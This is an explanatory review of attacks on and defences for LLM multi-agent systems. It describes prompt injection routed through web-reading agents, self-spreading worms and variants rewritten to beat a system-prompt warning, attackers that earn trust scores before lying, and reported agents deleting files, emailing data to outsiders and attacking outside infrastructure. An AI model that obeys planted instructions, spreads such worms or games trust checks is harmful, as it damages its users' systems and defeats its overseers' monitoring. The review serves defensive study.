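*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Tencent, explains in epidemic terms how agents might go wrong together without any attacker. One agent adopts an unsafe strategy by accident, others copy it, and some later correct themselves. If copying outpaces correction, a rare mistake can become a collective failure. The paper's motivating example is the OpenAI agents that shared a message board and attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure.

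If agents invent an unsafe shortcut in one of every 10,000 tasks, 1,000 agents that each complete 100 tasks would produce about ten such shortcuts. Whether each shortcut spreads depends on how many other agents see it and how readily they copy it.

Wu and colleagues tested the copying step with 20 scenarios in which an agent took over work in progress. Across four model set-ups, agents acted harmfully in 0–5% of normal tasks. When the inherited work already followed an unsafe plan, they carried out the harmful action in 40–95% of cases, which was 5 to 45 percentage points more often than when they were asked directly for the same harmful result. An agent that appears safe when tested alone can therefore still continue another agent's unsafe work.

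This experiment measured a single handoff between agents, not spread across many. The researchers used a modified model to write the unsafe work and inserted it into the next agent's history, so no agent had to discover or share it. Wu and colleagues say they have not shown a failure that spreads by itself, and their sample of normal tasks is too small to establish how often the first mistake occurs.

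An accidental outbreak may start at any agent, including one with few connections, because nobody chooses the starting point. It can also spread through links that the system's owner doesn't know about. Wu and colleagues examined 14 set-ups for testing agents and found possible routes between runs that were supposed to be independent. In mini-SWE-agent, a coding tool, they confirmed that information could pass between two such runs under the default settings. A map of the intended connections would show these agents with no links (a degree of zero).

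## Can an attacker reach the agents that matter most?

In the experiments that compared hubs with leaves, the researchers chose which agent to corrupt and rewrote its instructions themselves, which an outside attacker usually can't do. A compromised hub may mislead far more agents than a compromised leaf, but this only helps an attacker who can take over the hub.

### Which agents read outside text?

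In the team of four, the web reader is the only agent that opens pages written by strangers. The coder can run programs on the company's computers, but it gets its work from the orchestrator. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* calls agents in the web reader's position "edge agents". It notes that the core agents, which manage critical resources, rarely deal with outsiders and often accept messages only from approved senders. The easiest agents to reach therefore tend to have the least direct power.

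The orchestrator reads the user's request, so an attacker can reach it directly in any system that serves the public. In the tests by Kavathekar and colleagues, a malicious instruction in the user's request succeeded about three times as often as text planted in the environment. An honest user may also paste a supplier's document into a request without reading it closely, and the orchestrator then reads any text hidden in the document.

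For an agent further inside, each intermediary is another chance for the attack to fail. If a planted instruction has to get past $m$ agents in a row, and agent $i$ accepts it with probability $p_i$ once it arrives, the chance that it gets past all of them is

$$P=p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_m$$

Suppose the web reader accepts the instruction 60% of the time, and the orchestrator and the coder each accept it half the time. The coder then obeys it in 15% of attempts. If the coder opened web pages itself and was as easy to fool as the web reader, it would obey in 60% of attempts. In the experiment with mind viruses, beliefs usually stalled at the second hop, which suggests that intermediaries can provide real protection.

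But an attacker may be able to try again. If each attempt has a 15% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 80% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because a model that rejects a message once will often reject similar ones.

Designers can also deliberately separate reading from acting. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) used one agent to inspect untrusted material and another to take privileged actions. The first could send the second only compact hints about what to do next. In tests on software engineering and tool use, this prevented prompt injection attacks, and the agents still did their tasks well.

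### Attacks that stopped at the first agent

*Don't Trust Your Upstream* tested two existing attacks, one of which uses malicious pop-up windows, on single agents and on teams. The attacks succeeded in 37% to 77% of tests against single agents, depending on the attack and the language model. Neither attack succeeded against the teams, which used three multi-agent frameworks (Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL), with any of the models.

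The comparison makes teams look safer than they are, because the two sets of tests used different definitions of a successful attack. An attack on a single agent succeeded if the agent clicked a pop-up or gave a wrong output, while an attack on a team succeeded only if the team carried out a harmful action, such as deleting a file. In LangManus, the pop-up planted harmful instructions in the web-browsing agent, but they didn't spread to the agents after it. The same result might have counted as a success against a single agent.

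Neither attack had been designed to pass through several agents. The researchers then showed that an attacker could reach privileged agents in all three frameworks, with success rates of 40% to 78% depending on the set-up. An agent with no outside contact is still exposed if it trusts other agents that have outside contact.

### Does a secret topology help?

An attacker who doesn't know which agents exchange messages may waste effort on the wrong ones, so some operators keep the topology secret. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* found that this offers weak protection, because an outsider can infer the topology from what the agents write. A small team's topology is also easier to guess, since four agents with two-way links can form only six differently shaped connected networks, and many teams probably keep their framework's default.

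A network's structure is even harder to keep secret from someone who already controls one of its agents. This can happen in collaborations where each organisation runs its own agent, such as joint research between universities. In *Web Weaver*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a network an attacker could infer from a single compromised agent. The table averages their results over four sets of questions. The score (F1) combines the share of inferred links that are real with the share of real links the attacker finds, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

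| Topology | Web Weaver | Older comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Tree | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Star | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Complete | 0.95 | 0.47 |

The older method recovered much more of the links in stars and complete networks than in chains, while the newer one recovered most of the links in every topology. The small differences in the first column mean little, since some of the published scores don't match the precision and recall figures beside them. The tests used small models, mostly from 2024, and teams of up to 20 agents.

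How much this information helps an attacker depends on the topology. A complete network revealed the most, but all its positions are alike, so a map of it doesn't help an attacker choose between them. In a star, the map identifies the hub but doesn't give the attacker control of it, so restricting access to the hub still offers some protection after an attacker has the map.

### Displayed identity and trust

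An attacker who controls only a leaf can gain influence if the orchestrator trusts that leaf more than the others. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, studied how this trust depends on the identity an agent displays. They built 1,890 tasks and ran them on 16 systems, which combined eight orchestrator models with three software packages for running agents.

In each task, an orchestrator had four subagents, one with a risky goal and three that served the user. The orchestrator could not change any files itself, so it had to decide which subagents to consult, whose advice to take and which one should do the work. It saw a list of the subagents that could show each one's model, whether the model was top-tier or cheaper, or whether it was from the orchestrator's own model family. Some lists hid these details and others gave false ones.

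Orchestrators obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6% when the labels were reversed. The share of tasks in which that response determined the action taken rose much less, from 18.1% to 25.3%. The labels therefore seem to have mattered most when the orchestrator was deciding which subagent to ask.

When Mao and colleagues changed a label, they also changed the set of models behind the subagents, so part of the difference may be due to the models.

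Once orchestrators had accepted risky advice, they often acted on it even when another subagent had contradicted it, doing so in an average of 72.0% of such cases across the 16 systems. This figure covers true, false and hidden labels, so it shows how persistent misplaced trust can be, regardless of its cause. When all four subagents had responded and contradicting evidence had arrived, the risk spread much less often if the orchestrator changed course before the first action (13.4% of tasks) than if it did so afterwards (56.5%).

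In a test with one orchestrator model, harm was greater in all three software packages when the agents' labels were verified as genuine, though the increase was tiny in one. A compromised agent can display its real name, so verification may increase trust in it without showing that its advice is safe. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements but reduced the final harm in only one of the three packages.

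Other experiments suggest that labels have a modest effect when agents can check the answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models unanimous wrong answers from seven peers.

| Peers who gave the wrong answer | Models that adopted it | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No group label | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Same group as the model | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Different group | 7.6% | 5.6% |

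The groups were either real, such as model families, or arbitrary, called Blue and Green. The arbitrary labels produced the largest drop, with only 4.2% adopting the other colour's wrong answer. Adding one peer who gave the right answer could backfire if that peer was an outsider, and models then followed their own group's wrong answer 21.4% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the effects of group labels.

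The two studies' results may differ because a label has more influence when a model has no other information to use. The models that Soffer and colleagues tested could work out the answer themselves, whereas an orchestrator chooses which agents to consult before it has read any of their advice.

Job titles can also give agents influence. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents discuss which of two pieces of writing was better. One agent was called "General Public" and the other had a title. Titles suggesting expertise or respected leadership had more influence than formal positions. In one set of GPT-4o discussions, agreement with an attorney's first choice rose from 60% to 70% by the fourth turn, while agreement with a judge's fell from 86% to 85%. Agents with titles were influential mainly because they kept to their views while their partners were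 more flexible. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, this may mean that a title makes its holder more stubborn.

Authority labels are dangerous because they make other agents more likely to accept an agent's answer, whether or not it is right. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that models became more likely to choose an answer endorsed by an authority even when it was wrong. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites studies in which agents dropped correct reasoning because a peer or user seemed to be an expert.

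### Connections, permissions and authority

The team of four has several kinds of power, and they belong to different agents.

| Agent | Outside text it reads directly | Connections | What it can do | Why others may trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The user's request | 3 | Assign work and deliver the result | The workers have instructions to follow it |
| Web reader | Web pages | 1 | Look things up | No other agent has seen the pages |
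| Coder | None | 1 | Write and run programs | It has the technical role |
| Reviewer | None | 1 | Approve or reject work | Its approval ends the checking |

Connections determine how many agents receive a message, so they matter most when the attacker wants to mislead the whole team.

An agent's permissions matter most when the attacker wants the system to take a particular action. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. They give the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, emails and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. The purchasing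 agent could do this damage even if it had no links to other agents.

Giving an agent a tool also gives it whatever access the tool needs, often without anyone noticing. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested agents with 122 tools that manage cloud computing, databases and personal data, and found that attempts to hijack the tools' privileges succeeded at consistently high rates.

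Perceived authority determines whether other agents act on a message, and it can also help an agent get permissions. In the tasks Mao and colleagues built, the orchestrator decided which subagent could change files, so a subagent that won the orchestrator's trust could get that permission and use it to do damage.

What an attacker needs depends on which agent they control and what they want to do. Suppose the attacker controls the web reader and wants to damage the company's computers. The web reader can't run programs, so the attacker needs the web reader's link to the orchestrator, the orchestrator's trust in the web reader's summary, and the coder's permission to run the code it writes. Removing any one of these blocks this route. To falsify the team's answer, the attacker needs only the link and the trust. An attacker who controls the coder needs only the permission to damage the computers.

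Withholding permissions from the orchestrator offers limited protection because it can still direct agents that have them. If the coder runs whatever the orchestrator asks for, an orchestrator that can't run programs is almost as dangerous as one that can. The orchestrators in the study of displayed identity had no direct power over files, but they could still cause harm by assigning the job to the wrong subagent.

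### What should defenders map?

Besides mapping which agents can message which others, defenders need to record what outside material each agent reads, including uploaded files, tool outputs and shared memory, and what each agent can change, spend, send or run. For each link, they should note whether the receiver checks what arrives, and whether it trusts the sender because of a record of good work or only because of a name or title.

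They can then follow each route from outside text to a damaging action. Singapore's guidance on agent security recommends a version of this called taint tracing, which Rajah & Tann Asia's *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI* describes as tracking how untrusted data moves through a system.

In the team of four, one such route runs from the supplier's web page to the web reader, the orchestrator, the coder and the company's computers. The reviewer isn't on this route because the coder can run a script before the reviewer sees it. Degree and betweenness wouldn't show this difference between the coder and the reviewer, since both agents have the same scores.

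An attacker's reach also depends on the kind of data a link carries. One attack in *Don't Trust Your Upstream* failed because the exposed agent took in mostly numerical market data, which left little room for planted instructions. A link that carries only numbers or a choice from a fixed list is therefore harder to exploit than one that carries free text, although an attacker could still falsify the numbers.

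The map also goes out of date as agents gain tools or create subagents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a register of approved agents and their roles, regularly comparing it with the agents running, and denying access to any agent that isn't listed.

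## Which agents should defenders protect first?

The routes from outside text to damaging actions may pass through more agents than a defender can protect thoroughly. Network scientists have studied a similar choice of which nodes to protect since around 2000, mostly for computer viruses and vaccination. In their models, a protected node cannot catch an infection or pass it on, so protecting a node limits the spread as much as deleting it would.

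### Why hubs usually come first

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, deleted nodes from two simulated networks of 10,000 nodes, one in which every node had a similar number of links and one in which a few hubs had very many. In the network with hubs, deleting a random 5% of the nodes left the average distance between the others unchanged, while deleting the best-connected 5% doubled it. That network broke into fragments once the best-connected 18% had been deleted, compared with 28% for the network without hubs. A map of the Internet broke up after losing about 3%. Albert and colleagues presented this as a weakness that attackers could exploit, but a defender who vaccinates the same nodes confines an infection to one fragment.

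An infection can die out even if the network stays connected. *Immunization of complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2002) simulated an infection that nodes can catch again after recovering, much as an agent may remain vulnerable after an operator clears its memory. In a network with hubs, protecting about 16% of the nodes, starting with the best connected, ended the infection. Random protection worked only when it covered almost every node. In a network whose nodes had similar numbers of connections, the defender had to protect about 38% of them, and choosing the best-connected ones was no better than choosing at random.

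The network described earlier, in which 90% of agents have two links and 10% have 22, shows why. Protecting a random share $g$ of the agents multiplies the reproduction number $R$ by $1-g$, so the outbreak shrinks once

$$g>1-\frac1R$$

Protecting a hub does more because it closes 22 links at once. The table shows the share of all agents a defender must protect to reduce $R$ to 1.

| Chance that a contact succeeds | $R$ with no protection | Protecting agents at random | Protecting hubs first |
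|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 17% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 6.0 | 83% | 8.7% |

At the higher success rate, the defender has to protect nearly nine in ten hubs, so protecting only a few would achieve little.

### Finding hubs without a map

The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) points out that the information that makes targeting so effective is often missing. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, 2003) proposed acquaintance immunization, which works without it. The defender picks a random node, then protects a random contact of that node. This selects well-connected nodes more often because they are contacts of more nodes. In the network above, hubs make up 10% of the agents but about 55% of the contacts selected.

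Cohen and colleagues calculated that, in networks with very large hubs, this method reduces the share of nodes that need protection from nearly 100% to about 25%. Protecting only nodes that at least two others have named reduces that share further. *Improving immunization strategies* (Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues, 2007) reports that the method still requires protecting more nodes than targeting hubs directly, and presents another local method that performed almost as well as the best known strategy.

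The owner of a small team can usually use its configuration to see which agents are connected. Acquaintance immunization would be more useful where agents belong to different organisations or influence one another through files. For instance, a defender could pick assistants at random and screen a document that each has recently read. Widely read documents would come up most often. On a platform like Moltbook, the defender should ask whose posts an agent reads. Asking who comments on its posts would turn up the busiest commenters, most of whom are not the agents that attract the most attention.

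### Sending a correction first

A defender can also respond with a message that spreads by itself. In *Limiting the Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (Budak, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2011), a falsehood and a correction compete in a version of the independent cascade model. People keep whichever message reaches them first, and the correction wins ties. If everyone who hears the correction accepts it and passes it on, it saves person $w$ whenever

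$$d_L(w)+r\le d_C(w)$$

Here $d_L(w)$ is the number of steps to $w$ from the nearest person who starts the correction, $d_C(w)$ is the number of steps the falsehood takes to reach $w$, and $r$ is the correction's delay. Under this assumption, adding more people to start the correction brings diminishing returns, so the greedy method keeps its 63% guarantee. If people sometimes ignore the correction, the guarantee can fail.

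Budak and colleagues tested several ways of choosing who should start a correction on Facebook networks. In a network of 12,814 people, a correction that began a fifth of the way through the falsehood's spread saved 90–95% of those who would otherwise have believed the falsehood, even when only one person started the correction. When each link was equally likely to carry either message, corrections started by ten people saved an average of 72%.

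Starting late saved few people. Choosing the best-connected people then worked especially badly, because the falsehood had often reached them already. It worked better to choose people the falsehood hadn't reached but who would mislead the most others if it did. Hubs are therefore the natural agents to protect before an attack, but they may be a poor choice once one is well under way.

*Cowpox*, a 2025 defence for agents that process images, similarly distributes a "cure" that protects agents before they encounter the attack and helps infected ones recover. Such a cure depends on agents accepting material from their peers, which also lets a worm spread.

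### A warning in the system prompt

These models assume that a protected node is completely immune. Making a real agent immune is harder, but one of the simplest methods has worked well against worms. Papadopoulos and colleagues, whose mind viruses appeared earlier, added a short paragraph to agents' standing instructions, warning that some agents carry ideas designed to spread and telling each agent to refuse any request that asks it both to do something and to pass the request on.

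Without the warning, some worms spread reliably and made agents take one of four actions, from writing an advert to deleting files. The warning stopped all four. Some warned agents persuaded the infected agent to remove the worm from its own instructions.

The researchers also tested the warning against worms adapted to get past it. They had a language model rewrite the worms over 15 generations, using transcripts of the failed attempts. None of the more than 150 variants spread beyond one hop. In rare cases, a warned agent carried out the requested action but refused to pass the worm on. That stops an outbreak, but the damage may already be done if, for example, the agent is the coder and the action is deleting files.

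This is good evidence for such a simple defence, but it has limits. The adapted worms targeted only Claude Haiku 4.5, and the search for them didn't use established methods of overriding a model's instructions. The worms also had to contain an open request for agents to spread them, which the warned agents could recognise. A web page with false documentation contains no such request. A warning in the system prompt also doesn't help if the attacker can edit that prompt.

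Nandy studied 14 routes for prompt injection and found that protective instructions in the system prompt failed, because attackers manipulate the same text the model relies on for those instructions. This need not contradict the result for worms, since an ordinary injection may contain no request to spread. Injections sent through messages between agents succeeded in 31% of attempts. Four defences built into the system's design rather than the prompt reduced the success rate across all the attacks to 4.2%.

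Developers can also train models to give trusted instructions more weight than other text. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), an overview, concludes that this reduces prompt injection but does not eliminate it.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

A stronger defence keeps outside text away from the part of an agent that chooses its actions. CaMeL, a design for single agents, uses two models. The first receives the user's request but none of the untrusted material, and writes a program specifying which tools to use. The second extracts values for the program from the untrusted material, but has no tools. A planted instruction can change a value or affect which of the program's branches runs, but it can't add a new step.

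Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that a team can remain vulnerable even when every agent uses CaMeL. In their example, the researchers planted an instruction in a database of job applicants' details. An orchestrator asked one agent to retrieve the details, then asked a second agent to send a summary to a colleague. The first agent and the orchestrator both treated the planted instruction as data. But the orchestrator included the summary in its message to the second agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. The second agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to an outsider.

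The researchers closed this gap by splitting every hand-off into two channels. One carries instructions, and the software blocks any that depend on a tool's output. The other carries data, which never reaches the receiving agent's planning model. The table shows the attack success rate in 949 tests for each model and level of protection.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with separate channels |
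|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Protecting each agent removed most of the risk. The attacks that still succeeded all passed through a hand-off, and the separate channels stopped them. An attacker who knew about that gap could aim for it, so the average of 0.2% may understate its importance. GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable despite its score without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that, in large tests, attacks adapted to their targets have succeeded against every frontier model evaluated.

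False information can still pass through the data channel. If the web reader misreports the supplier's documentation, the coder may put the error into the script. The design makes it harder for outside text to take over the orchestrator, but it treats the orchestrator's own instructions as trusted. If an attacker has rewritten the orchestrator's system prompt, the other agents will still follow its orders.

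### Permissions, files and checks on the orchestrator

Permissions limit what an attacker can do with a compromised agent, so defenders may want to reconsider letting agents edit their own standing instructions. In the mind virus experiments, infected agents that had stored the worm in those instructions infected the next agent 55% of the time. The rate was 17% when they had stored it in another file, mostly because they didn't try to spread it. Making the instructions read-only might therefore slow a worm. However, the agents chose where to store the text, so those that chose another file may have been less persuaded to begin with.

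Subagents need limits too. *When Child Inherits* (2026) proposes a registry that links each agent's role to the resources it may use, so the system can check an agent's authority before granting access. In the team of four, the registry might let the coder run programs in a test folder but not open customer records. If the coder then tried to follow a planted instruction to copy those records, the system would deny it access.

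Screening widely read files could protect many agents at once. In one of the file-sharing simulations described earlier, most infections stemmed from a single document, so blocking it early might have prevented most of that outbreak. Hardening one agent that read the document would have prevented far fewer infections. If the screening tool is a language model, it should not be able to act on what it reads, because the file may contain instructions aimed at it.

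An orchestrator needs a check that doesn't depend on what it passes on. The experiments by Abedini and colleagues support this indirectly, since honest agents resisted an attacker better when they could also hear from other honest agents. A reviewer in the team of four could receive the user's original request directly and compare it with the finished script. A reviewer that knows only what the orchestrator tells it may approve a script that works but doesn't do what the user asked. The reviewer would also need the power to stop delivery, or a compromised orchestrator could ignore it.

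### What protection costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested their defence on 112 multi-step professional tasks. Using CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and the separate channels reduced it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Completion fell partly because the planning model has to write its program before anyone knows what the data will look like.

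Even the strongest models therefore complete about 14 fewer tasks in every 100 under the full defence. That may be acceptable for an agent that approves payments but not for one that drafts meeting notes. A company that already uses CaMeL in every agent has less reason to hesitate over adding the separate channels, because they reduce task completion only slightly further.

Protection can also make agents worse at working together. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tested general safety instructions and "vaccines", which are false memories of having handled a malicious message safely. These defences reduced the spread of malicious instructions but tended to reduce collaboration.

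The warning against mind viruses could have a similar drawback. "The deadline has moved to Friday, so update your plan and tell the others" is a sensible message, but it asks the recipient to do something and pass the message on. A defender who adds the warning should check that agents still act on messages like this one.

### Hubs only, or every agent?

Defenders should give every agent the protections that are easy to add. A warning takes only a few lines, so giving it only to the hub would save almost nothing. Deciding which agents to protect is harder for more burdensome protections, such as human approval or a design that reduces the number of tasks completed.

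In a star network, protecting the hub is a good start because a worm has to pass through it to get from one worker to another, although shared memory may let the worm bypass it. In a complete network, every agent connects directly to every other, so protecting one agent does less to contain a worm. If defenders protect one of six agents, a compromised agent can still reach four others directly.

Protecting only the best-connected agents can also miss those with dangerous permissions, such as the coder, and those most exposed to content from strangers, such as the web reader. In the team of four, a defender might therefore use expensive protection for both the orchestrator's handling of the web reader's summary and the coder's permission to run programs.

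A hub that screens every message also becomes a single point of failure. Suppose a protected orchestrator stops 90% of planted instructions, and the coder obeys any that get through. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. If the coder also stops 90% of the instructions that reach it, and the two checks fail independently, that chance falls to about 10%. False alarms also do more damage at the hub, because an orchestrator that wrongly rejects 5% of legitimate messages disrupts the whole team, while a reviewer with the same error rate disrupts only the work it reviews.

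If both agents are copies of one model and were given the same warning, an attack that gets past one of the two checks may also get past the other, so a second check helps more if it works differently. For example, software that prevents the coder's programs from connecting to the internet will block a data leak even if both agents have accepted the attacker's instruction.

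## Can trust scores and monitoring contain a compromised agent?

Warnings, permissions and separate channels mainly help before an attack succeeds. Once an attacker controls an agent, the other agents need a way to identify it and discount its messages. One approach weights each agent's messages by a score based on its past work. Another searches the conversation for an agent that behaves abnormally, then silences or repairs it.

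### Weighting messages by past accuracy

Abedini and colleagues tested trust scores in the same kind of discussion they used to compare hubs with leaves. The system's owner asks the agents questions with known answers, then gives each agent a score between 0 and 1. Only the answer an agent gives before reading any messages counts, so an honest agent doesn't lose trust because an attacker misled it. During a discussion, each message is labelled with its sender's score. The agents are told to follow the answer with the most trust behind it, even if another answer has more votes.

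In one version, each agent's score is the square of its accuracy on ten warm-up questions, so an agent that gets 80% right scores 0.64. The scores then stay fixed. In another, every agent starts at 0.5 and the owner updates the scores after a random 20% of the questions. A combined version starts with the warm-up and continues with random updates. The table gives the attack success rate for each.

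| Model | No scores | Random updates | Fixed after warm-up | Fixed, attacker earned trust first | Warm-up and updates, attacker earned trust first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

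When the attacker lied from the start, fixed trust scores cut its success rate against Qwen3-235B from 0.22 to 0.03. But an attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly and lied afterwards had a high score, which made its lies more convincing and raised its success rate to 0.61. Continuing to update the scores lowered that rate to 0.08.

Other models recovered less. GPT-5 mini's rate fell from 0.83 to 0.35, still almost twice its rate with no defence. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.5 also finished above their undefended rates. For three of the five models, a team facing this attacker would have done better without trust scores.

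The rates average over attackers at the hub, at a leaf and in a complete network. If the three are weighted equally, GPT-OSS-120B's average of 0.95 means the attacker succeeded more than 80% of the time in all three cases. In the main experiments, which had no trust scores, a leaf attacker succeeded against the same model only 8% of the time. An undeserved reputation can therefore give a leaf as much influence as a hub.

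This attacker knew which questions were the warm-up, and Abedini and colleagues call that a worst case. Random checks are harder to anticipate, but they lower an agent's score only after it has given a wrong answer. They may also miss an attacker that targets a few specific decisions.

Questions with known answers are much harder to find for most real work than for a multiple-choice test. The company in the earlier example could occasionally give its reviewer a script with a known bug, or send its web reader to a page the company has already checked. Testing whether the orchestrator assigns work sensibly would be harder, because there may be several good ways to assign it. The test tasks also need to resemble real ones, or the scores will measure the wrong skill.

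Ten questions also give only a rough estimate. An honest agent that is right 80% of the time has about a one-in-eight chance of getting six or fewer right, which would give it a score of 0.36 or less.

### Scoring agents without an answer key

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, replaced the answer key with a judge, which is another language model. After each task, the judge rates the team's answer with a reward $r$ between −1 and 1. It also reads the conversation and estimates each agent's contribution $c$ to that answer. An agent's credibility then changes from $C$ to

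$$C_{\text{new}}=C\,(1+\eta\,c\,r)$$

where $\eta$ sets how fast the scores move. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.2, two agents both start at 0.5, and the team gives a bad answer with a reward of −1. An agent that contributed 0.8 falls to 0.42, while one that contributed 0.1 falls only to 0.49. A coordinator, which is also a language model, uses the scores to weigh the agents' answers on the next task.

Most of the tests put three attackers in a team of five, so a simple majority could be dishonest. The agents used small models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the judge was GPT-4o mini. On mathematics and research questions, credibility scores usually raised accuracy by 5 to 51 percentage points over the same coordinator without them, but in one case they lowered it by 7 points. On a set of mathematics and statistics questions, accuracy with the scores stayed near 31% whether the team had one attacker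 or four, while the alternatives never exceeded 24%.

Simple majority voting did better than credibility scores on school mathematics problems, even when most of the agents were attackers. Some attackers switched to the right answer during the discussion, which suggests their attacks were not very persistent. The judge also made mistakes about who had contributed what, and sometimes gave an attacker more credit than an honest agent.

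How well credibility scores work depends heavily on that judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini with a 3-billion-parameter model cut the accuracy of the best-performing team by 54%. On programming problems, where even GPT-4o mini judged poorly, teams with credibility scores solved 12–16%, compared with 32% for a single agent. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that if a team needs a judge much stronger than its members, the owner might do better to give the task to the judge.

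### Tracing influence back from the answer

A monitor can also look for unusual influence without judging whether an answer is right. *Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each agent in each round as a separate node. A language model outside the team scores every message from node $i$ to node $j$. The score $g_{ij}$ is 1 if the receiver's next output follows the message, −1 if it contradicts the message, and 0 if the message made little difference.

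The method then works backwards. In the last round, an agent scores 1 if it agrees with the team's final answer and −1 if it doesn't. An earlier node's score depends on the nodes that received its messages:

$$\text{Score}(i)=\frac{1}{k_i}\sum_j g_{ij}\,\text{Score}(j)$$

Here $k_i$ is the number of nodes that received a message from $i$. The monitor averages each agent's scores over the rounds and blocks an agent's messages if its average differs from the other agents' averages by a mean of at least 1.5. The researchers expect an attacker to score far below the other agents if they all reject it, and far above them if it persuades the team.

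With GPT-4o agents answering exam questions, the method identified the attacker 91% of the time in flat teams of five and 93% of the time in hierarchies of seven. In the flat teams, an attack reduced accuracy from 89% to 76%, and the defence restored it to 86%.

Those detection rates don't count honest agents silenced by mistake. A test with no attacker gives a rough check on such false alarms. Accuracy in flat teams was 90% with no defence and 89% with the monitor, so any false alarms did little harm.

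Trust scores could do more harm when an honest agent is the only one that is right. If four agents agree on a wrong answer and the fifth keeps contradicting them, the four each score 1 and the fifth scores −1. The fifth agent's score differs from the others by an average of 2, so the monitor blocks the only agent with the correct answer. Because the scores measure agreement and influence, an honest dissenter can score the same as a failed attacker.

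### Learning what an attack looks like

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detector trained on examples. After each round, the system converts the agents' messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A graph neural network then combines each agent's numbers with those of its neighbours to estimate the probability that the agent is under attack. The system removes a suspect's outgoing links, so the suspect can still receive messages but can't send any.

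One defence uses a detector trained on conversations with labelled attackers and tested on chains, trees, stars and random networks. The attacks used corrupted instructions, false memories and harmful text returned by tools. In stars of DeepSeek-V3 agents answering commonsense questions, the defence reduced the share of wrong or malicious agents after three rounds from 74% to 29%. The share had been 25% before the agents exchanged messages, so the defence prevented most of the spread but did not correct existing errors. A detector trained on teams of eight also worked on larger ones, reducing the share from 51% to 12% in a system of 65 agents.

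G-Safeguard failed in some cases. With it on, attacks through tools on Claude 3.5 Haiku agents arranged in a star succeeded 25% of the time, up from 17% without it. The star results don't separate cases where the hub was an attacker from those where it was honest. When Wu and colleagues ran G-Safeguard on teams with no attacker, flat teams were 87% accurate, compared with 90% without the defence.

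Wang and colleagues note that their detector can act only after an attacker has corrupted at least one agent. By then other agents may have accepted the false claim. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *INFA-Guard* that these misled agents keep spreading it after the defence has dealt with the original attacker. After three rounds, attack success was 11% higher for false memories and 30% higher for tool attacks under a defence that dealt only with attackers than under one that also dealt with misled agents.

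INFA-Guard therefore tries to detect both attackers and the agents they mislead. It replaces attackers with copies of an agent it classifies as honest, and uses a language model to remove harmful content from misled agents' replies. With GPT-4o-mini agents, attacks through tools succeeded 67.5% of the time with no defence, 13.1% with G-Safeguard and 2.1% with INFA-Guard. *PropGuard* (2026) similarly traces harmful influence to its source while letting honest messages through.

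### Catching messages before they arrive

Some later detectors, including *BlindGuard* (2025) and the XG-Guard system in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), learn what normal conversations look like, so they need no labelled attacks. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea but checks messages before the recipient reads them. It estimates how a message would change the team's state. If the result looks abnormal, it blocks a message from outside or asks the sending agent to rewrite an internal one.

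The researchers compared the systems on teams of eight GPT-4o-mini agents, averaging over four topologies and four kinds of attack.

| Defence | Task accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 34.6% |
| BlindGuard | 76.1% | 20.3% |
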